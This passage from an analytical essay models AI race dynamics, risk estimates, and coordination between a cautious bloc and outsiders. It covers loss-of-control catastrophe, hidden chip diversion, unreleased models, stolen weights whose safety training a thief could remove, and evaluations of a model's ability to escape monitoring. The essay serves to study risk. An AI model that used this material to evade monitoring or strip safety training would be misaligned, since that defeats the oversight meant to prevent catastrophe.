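One company's restraint reduces risk much less than the common rule does. If one company adopts the rule's pace and the other two choose their own, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. Total risk falls to 57 percent, a drop that is 27 percent of the one the common rule would bring. Little of this drop comes from the rivals' response. If they kept racing as before, risk would still fall to 61 percent, because a third of the industry would be much safer.

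Gan found that when one company shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company earns whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Gan assumed the 18 months, choosing how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three companies would race at exactly that pace. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule would lower total risk to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, the assumed race can't be reproduced, however strongly the prize rewards speed.

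### Safety improvements that encourage risk

Earlier sections treated shared safety methods as a simple reduction in *r*, but developers who feel safer may go faster. When Gan raised every racing company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raised their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Total risk fell to 54 percent, while a common rule with the same safety share would have cut it to 4 percent. When safety research became more productive instead, faster racing offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

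In a different model, better safety can even raise the total risk of catastrophe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) consider two states that learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states use their strongest version whenever its risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. A safety method that lowered the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to stop waiting, which would raise the chance of an eventual disaster.

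Further safety improvements lower the risk once the technology is safe enough that everyone is already using the strongest version. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they are willing to use a more dangerous version. Sharing safety methods is therefore less likely to backfire with a reckless outsider than with a cautious one that is holding back out of fear. A bloc could reduce the problem by asking for restraint in return for its methods.

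### When two developers slow down by themselves

Developers who can watch each other may not need a binding rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further above it the firm gets.

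The model's equilibria are patterns of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own plan. Both firms may race forever, or they may keep to the threshold together, which is called pacing. Which of these patterns are stable depends on how the danger of racing compares with its rewards.

Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 as its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 as its rival's does, and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains profit growth of (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1. These numbers are the boundaries between three cases, where the hazard is an average that summarises the rising danger of a race:

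- If the hazard of racing is below 0.5, the firms can't keep up a permanent pace together, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is above 1, racing forever is no longer stable. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even though its rival kept going.

Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries, because firms gain less by moving ahead of it. The firms consider only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

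In the middle case for a bloc with one outsider, pacing, the outsider races until it catches up. Meanwhile the bloc stays at the threshold, or pauses if it is already above it, and the two then advance together. The bloc's lead lets it slow down, and it accepts losing that lead because it expects the outsider to stop racing once they are level. If it expects the outsider to keep racing, it would rather race now. If safety is too far behind, the bloc won't wait in either case, because it would give up too much profit while the danger continued.

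Two of the model's assumptions make outsiders look less dangerous. The first is that only the more capable firm creates risk, so a careless firm in second place does no harm. The second is that both firms benefit equally from all progress in safety. Waiting for an outsider to catch up would be far less attractive if the outsider had its own hidden methods and a high *r*.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for six months, it can break the agreement and gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. In the middle case, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track internal models before release. Knowledge makes a single decisive race more dangerous because it shows a team how much safety it must give up to win, but when firms keep reacting to each other, it also lets them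 punish cheating. A regime that depends on restraint from outsiders needs knowledge that serves this second purpose.

### When states would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a simpler choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each of two states can race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins, or pause to make its system fully safe. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing here is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

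The outcome depends mostly on how bad the states think a loss of control would be, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Take their case of bitter rivals who are fairly sure that the more capable side will win. Their formulas give these results for two equal states:

- Below a cost of 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does and race if the other races. They have a problem of trust.
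- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both take the same precautions, it will pause whatever its rival does once the cost reaches 1.4. The laggard pauses only once the cost reaches 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The total risk is 38 percent of 15 percent, or 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

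A lead can therefore make a pause possible without trust. At a cost of 5, two equal states might still race because each fears that the other will. A state with the larger lead would pause without any promise from its rival, and the rival would then prefer to pause too. A bloc in that position could start a moratorium by itself.

This depends on the model's assumption that the race ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues note that a loser might still build its own system, which would change both the risk and the states' choices. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more than two states.

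### Reckless, resigned or more careful outsiders

These models make different predictions about what an outsider does as it falls further behind. In the moratorium model, it becomes more willing to race, because the danger it creates counts against it only if it wins. Racing multiplies its chance of winning, however small, and has little downside for it. But in that model, an outsider with almost no chance of winning also adds almost no risk.

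According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an outsider that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back until it catches up. One that is highly hostile and closer to the leader's level cuts corners for a chance to win. In the full paper, Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which a runner far behind gives up, a runner level with the leader can win fairly, and a runner slightly too far back can win only by cheating. The risk may then fall when the outsider catches up, because it no longer has to cut corners to have a chance.

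In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes both sides more careful. When capabilities are known, Emery and colleagues give the laggard's safety as (1 − *E*) × *d*/*E*, where *E* is enmity and *d* is the lead. If the outsider is the laggard, an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 leave the bloc with a 60 percent risk and the outsider with 80 percent, if it ever made an attempt. Doubling the lead lowers these risks to 20 and 60 percent. At full enmity, the outsider takes no precautions, however far behind it is.

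Whether an outsider that is behind gives up or gambles recklessly depends mainly on the consequences of a failed gamble. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a weak outsider can cause a disaster but has little hope of winning, so it prefers to wait. It would have no reason to wait if it could gamble without that danger. For critical attempts, an outsider's system has to be powerful before it can fail catastrophically. The most worrying outsider is therefore a hostile one that is close enough to build such a system but too far behind to win with normal precautions. Slightly extending a short lead could put a nearly level rival in that position, so a bloc that wants to discourage a hostile rival by getting ahead may need a large lead.

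### Whether consolidation gives the bloc room to slow down

Forethought argues that pooling chips could give a merged project a longer lead. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing with China, because the United States could slow down later without losing its lead. One project might also be harder to steal from than several, which would help protect the lead.

But Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. A centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It could also try harder and earlier to steal the model, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The domestic benefit is also uncertain, because teams inside a single project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies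 without a merger. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

The formula for two teams shows how these effects could cancel out. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the risk is 40 percent. If a merger raises the lead to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 20 percent. If the merger also frightens the rival and raises enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 50 percent. The risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so it stays the same if both grow by a third.

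A bloc can therefore reduce the risk by making its victory less frightening. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by AI developers to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge has the same effect as lower enmity because it reduces both the loser's fear and the winner's gain. In the last example, both sides might pledge half their gains to causes that each values at 60 percent of its own victory. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the risk from 50 to 20 percent. If only the bloc made the pledge, the outsider's enmity would fall to 0.6 and the risk to 33 percent.

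The bloc could also offer knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it holds depends on how far behind the laggard is.

These promises change an outsider's behaviour only if it believes them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep everything. If the outsider thinks the bloc has only a 50 percent chance of honouring its one-sided pledge, the outsider's enmity falls only to 0.7, instead of 0.6, and the risk is 43 percent instead of 33. The bloc's pledge will be more credible if it commits before it has a decisive system, while others can still hold it to its word.

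## What is known about the values to put into the models

Researchers can count chips and test released models, so the number of outsiders and their lag have some measurements behind them. Nobody can yet measure how likely a critical attempt is to fail, how much a month of safety work helps, or whether a first success would stop later attempts. Values for those are judgments, and people who have thought hard about them disagree widely. (Calculations below that name no source are illustrations built on the published figures.)

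### Counting the outsiders

According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the United States has three frontier developers and China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. If Beijing decides for all the Chinese developers, as Plan A assumes, a modeller can count China as one outsider. If each company could go ahead alone, the number of outsiders, *m*, is at least several.

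The most detailed estimate for hidden projects is the AI Futures Project's analysis for Plan A. Astral Codex Ten explains how inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the planners' bad case. They estimate with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. Their median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The covert project in their scenario has only about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million at the start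 of 2029.

These figures describe an inspection system that nobody has built, and the planners say that members of their team had different intuitions. Real cases of chip smuggling offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations to have been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the number that reached China is 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's stock, because much smuggling goes unnoticed.

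Subtracting the known cases leaves about 360,000 that no public allegation covers, or 1.6 percent of the world's stock. This is very close to the share that Plan A's inspectors would miss, though the match is partly a coincidence. At the top of Epoch AI's 90 percent range, 1.6 million, the unseen share would be about 6 percent, and at the bottom it would be zero. The main unknown is what share of diversion investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

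Chips smuggled into China are also not necessarily hidden there, because the smugglers evaded American export controls and selling the chips inside China is legal. A Chinese government that meant to keep an agreement could help inspectors find these chips, but one that meant to cheat would already have a supply in the country.

### What a hidden project could do with its chips

A small share of the world's chips can still provide a lot of computing power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. The figure comes from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who attributes it to rapid algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more chips).

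An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 500,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in six days, and 95,000 would take a month. Scher and colleagues' treaty would prohibit training at 10^24 operations, which about 950 H100s could complete in a month. Epoch AI describes a single order of 2,400 chips, placed through a broker for a Chinese electrical appliance company. Those chips could reach the treaty's limit in twelve days.

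So Plan A's hidden project could easily train a model of today's size. Why, then, do the planners expect it to need more than a decade for an intelligence explosion? A critical system has to be invented first, and inventing it takes experiments, which need chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

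software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In the planners' scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development. A hidden project with 500,000 would have 0.5 percent of that half. If it had as much research labour as everyone else combined, it would progress at 0.005^0.45, or 9 percent, of their speed, so it would need 11 years to match one year of their progress. This agrees with the planners' figure of a decade, since the scenario's pause begins about a year before a full-speed race would reach superintelligence.

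The agreement doesn't hold for a larger project. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same year of work takes under seven years, and with 3 million, the full 1.5 percent, it takes about five. On the other hand, a hidden project would have far less labour, especially if most researchers are AI systems that need chips to run.

Leaked ideas could shorten the wait much more. Plan A would make AI research public, so a hidden project could use any new method as soon as it was published. To limit this, Plan A would have the open projects improve mainly by adding chips, which don't leak. If Kaplan is right that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, those projects would be giving up their main source of progress, and that restriction would be hard to enforce. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Tadepalli's calculation supports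 him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the extra chips the company would have bought to match.

Some methods also help mainly those with many chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If such a method leaked, it would be very useful to a state with half a million chips but nearly useless to a group with a few hundred.

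The decade also depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and one of the planners has written that hidden projects are much more worrying if it begins later. There may not be much time left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the AI Futures Project forecasters involved expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress.

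### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for Chinese models covers gaps ranging from four to 14 months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index.

The two figures for the open-weight gap, four months and 8 points, are not quite consistent. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, while gaining them in four months would require a pace of 24 points a year.

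One explanation is that models come out at intervals, so a laggard's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing it with the next model up or down will under- or overstate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth curves to both sides. Another explanation is that the frontier has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and, according to Lifland and colleagues, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If everyone doubled their speed and the gap stayed at 8 points, a seven-month lag would become three and a half months.

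Newspapers more often report the gap as a percentage of a test score. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, gave a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

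None of the percentages can go into the risk models, because a 3 percent difference might represent a year's work on a hard test or nothing on a test where every AI model scores close to the maximum. Good tests are also becoming scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public AI models are getting harder to measure.

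The choice of measure can change which model is ahead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A bloc that judged an outsider by its pretraining loss could therefore overestimate its lead by months.

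Computing power offers an independent way to estimate how fast a rival could progress without copying. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China had 7 percent of American computing power and equal labour, its own research would run at 30 percent of American speed under Greenblatt's formula. That happens to match Gan's simple formula, in which a follower seven months behind gets about 70 percent of its progress from the leader and the other 30 percent from its own work. This is weak support, because it compares two data centres rather than two countries, but it suggests that a leader that halted would have more than seven months before the follower caught up.

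### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these lags compare public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. If both sides held their models back for equally long, the public gap would still be right. Otherwise

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Suppose the public lag is seven months, and the leader waits five months before releasing a model while the follower waits one. The true lag is then 11 months, and a bloc that believed the public figure would hurry unnecessarily. If the follower held its models back longer than the leader did, the true lag would be shorter than the public one, and the bloc would wait too long.

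The difference could grow when it matters most. According to *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, it is at least plausible that a company whose AI systems were producing extremely powerful successors within months would want to do so in secret. The paper also lists objections: the company might need customers' interactions for training, employees might talk, and foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway.

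An agency that can find out about a model may also be able to steal it. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, judged that China had almost certainly penetrated the American frontier laboratories. A rival with a copy of the leader's unreleased model has no lag in that model, even if public comparisons show one.

### Whether outsiders are less careful

No developer has a record of critical attempts, so the evidence on *r* consists of what developers publish about their precautions. Developers inside a likely American-led bloc publish a fair amount. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining loss over time and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. According to Radar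 Digital, Anthropic would rather combine independent evaluators inside the laboratories with tests of a model's final abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

Neither proposal is binding. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers into more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by reward, which has its own alignment risks. The 2025 evaluation of published safety frameworks found that they are weakest on loss of control, which is the failure that matters in a critical attempt.

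Chinese developers signed neither of the autumn's two agreements. They also publish the weights of many of their best models, and a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, even if it turns out to be dangerous. This difference mostly affects how many people can make an attempt, and it is little evidence of how carefully the developer trained the model. A modeller who gave China's open programme a much higher *r* than an American company's would be relying on a general impression.

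Hidden projects, by definition, publish nothing. The argument for giving them a high *r* is that they have no outside evaluators and their staff can't openly report problems. Stolen weights keep whatever good behaviour the bloc had trained into them before the theft, but the thief could train it away and would not have the bloc's monitoring.

### How much safety work achieves

Two studies from August 2026 are relevant to the safety yield, σ, because AI systems would probably do much of the safety work during a lead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

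In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models a harder task, choosing the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do as well as the best model about one time in 25.

AI can speed up safety work when somebody has already defined the failure and can measure it, but people still have to decide which research is worth doing. If each part takes half of a month's work, and AI makes the first ten times faster but leaves the second unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster, since 1/(0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8. The earlier yield of 0.086 a month would rise to about 0.16.

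Giving safety research more chips would also help. If Greenblatt's formula held for safety research, which nobody has tested, raising its share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent would make it 2.1 times as productive. Gan's simulation uses a factor of 1.6.

Neither study measured σ. Measuring it would require knowing how much a reduction in sycophancy in a small model lowers the chance of catastrophe from a very powerful one. σ could be close to zero if the worst failures are those that a system hides or that appear only at higher capability. A range from zero to 0.17 allows for this, and also for a σ up to twice the value used so far.

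### Three outsiders

The next table gives a central value and a range for each input, for one outsider of each kind. Only the values for the rival's lag come from measurements.

| Outsider | Risk of its attempt (*r*) | Months behind | Chance the bloc stops it (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 40% (10–75%) | 7 (4–14) | 30% (0–80%) |
| Covert project | 60% (20–90%) | 120 (24–180) | 90% (50–99%) |
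| Group with stolen weights | 50% (20–90%) | 12 (0–36) | 70% (30–95%) |

If the bloc had no lead, its risk would be 40 percent, with a range from 10 to 75 percent. The upper limit is the AI Futures Project's example for AI developed at full speed. The rival gets the same values because the evidence doesn't show that it is less careful. The rival is hard to stop because stopping it could mean war. The covert project is easier to stop because the bloc would have years to build defences and look for it. In the planners' scenario, lie detectors and better verification convince both governments by 2040 that no such project exists. The thieves' lag is the time they need to steal a critical system, find chips and get it running.

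The rival is the nearest, so the bloc has seven months for safety work. With σ at 0.086, this lowers the bloc's risk from 40 to 24 percent. Each outsider then adds the risk that it gets past the bloc and fails:

- The rival adds 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 percent.
- The covert project adds 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent.
- The thieves add 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent.

The world survives with probability 0.756 × 0.72 × 0.94 × 0.85, or 43 percent, so total risk is 57 percent. This assumes that all three outsiders make an attempt unless the bloc stops them. If one of them has an even chance of trying, its contribution to total risk halves.

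Suppose the bloc replaced three American companies that would each have made an attempt at 40 percent risk. With no regime, and the same protection after a first success, total risk would be 88 percent. If everyone joined and the bloc took two years, total risk would be 6 percent. The three outsiders therefore erode 62 percent of the benefit, although the partial regime still triples the chance of survival compared with no regime.

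### Which unknown matters most

The table below varies one input, or one group of inputs, across its range and leaves the others at their central values.

| What varies | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Danger of every attempt, including the bloc's | 19% to 85% |
| Chance of stopping every outsider | 33% to 79% |
| Danger of the rival's attempt | 44% to 71% |
| Danger of the bloc's attempt with no lead | 46% to 73% |
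| One to three attempts by the rival's companies | 57% to 77% |
| Chance of stopping the rival | 44% to 64% |
| Chance of stopping the thieves | 50% to 67% |
| Safety yield | 51% to 65% |
| Chance of stopping the covert project | 54% to 68% |
| Danger of the thieves' attempt | 52% to 63% |
| Thieves' lag | 57% to 65% |
| Rival's lag | 52% to 60% |
| Danger of the covert project's attempt | 55% to 58% |
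| Covert project's lag | No change |

Total risk depends most on how dangerous a critical attempt is, which is also the input experts disagree about most. A modeller has good reason to vary this danger for all developers at once, because if alignment is hard for the bloc, it is probably hard for the others. The rival's lag is the best measured input, but it changes total risk by only eight points, so better benchmarks would do little to narrow the forecast.

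The order depends partly on the ranges, since a wider range produces a larger change. Someone sure that attempts carry between 30 and 50 percent risk would find that protection against later attempts matters more. The lags would also matter more if *c* depended on them. A covert project two years behind instead of ten would face weaker defences, and if that cut the chance of stopping it from 90 to 50 percent, total risk would rise to 68 percent.

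The choice of which outsider to deal with depends less on the inputs than total risk does. If the rival joined, the bloc would have 12 months instead of seven, and total risk would fall from 57 to 33 percent. Preventing the theft would lower it to 49 percent, and finding the covert project in advance would lower it to 54 percent. Bringing in the rival still reduces risk the most in all but two rows of the table that varies one input at a time. Preventing theft reduces it more if thieves could strike as soon as the bloc had a critical system, and slightly more if the bloc could stop them only 30 percent of the time.

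Theft could also produce more than one attempt. Suppose the thieves publish the weights and ten groups run them. The copies share any flaw, so there is a 50 percent chance that all ten are dangerous; otherwise, none is. If they are dangerous, the bloc has to stop all ten. With a 70 percent chance of stopping each one, it would succeed only 3 percent of the time. Total risk rises from 57 to 74 percent, as much as if the rival's companies had made nearly three attempts instead of one.
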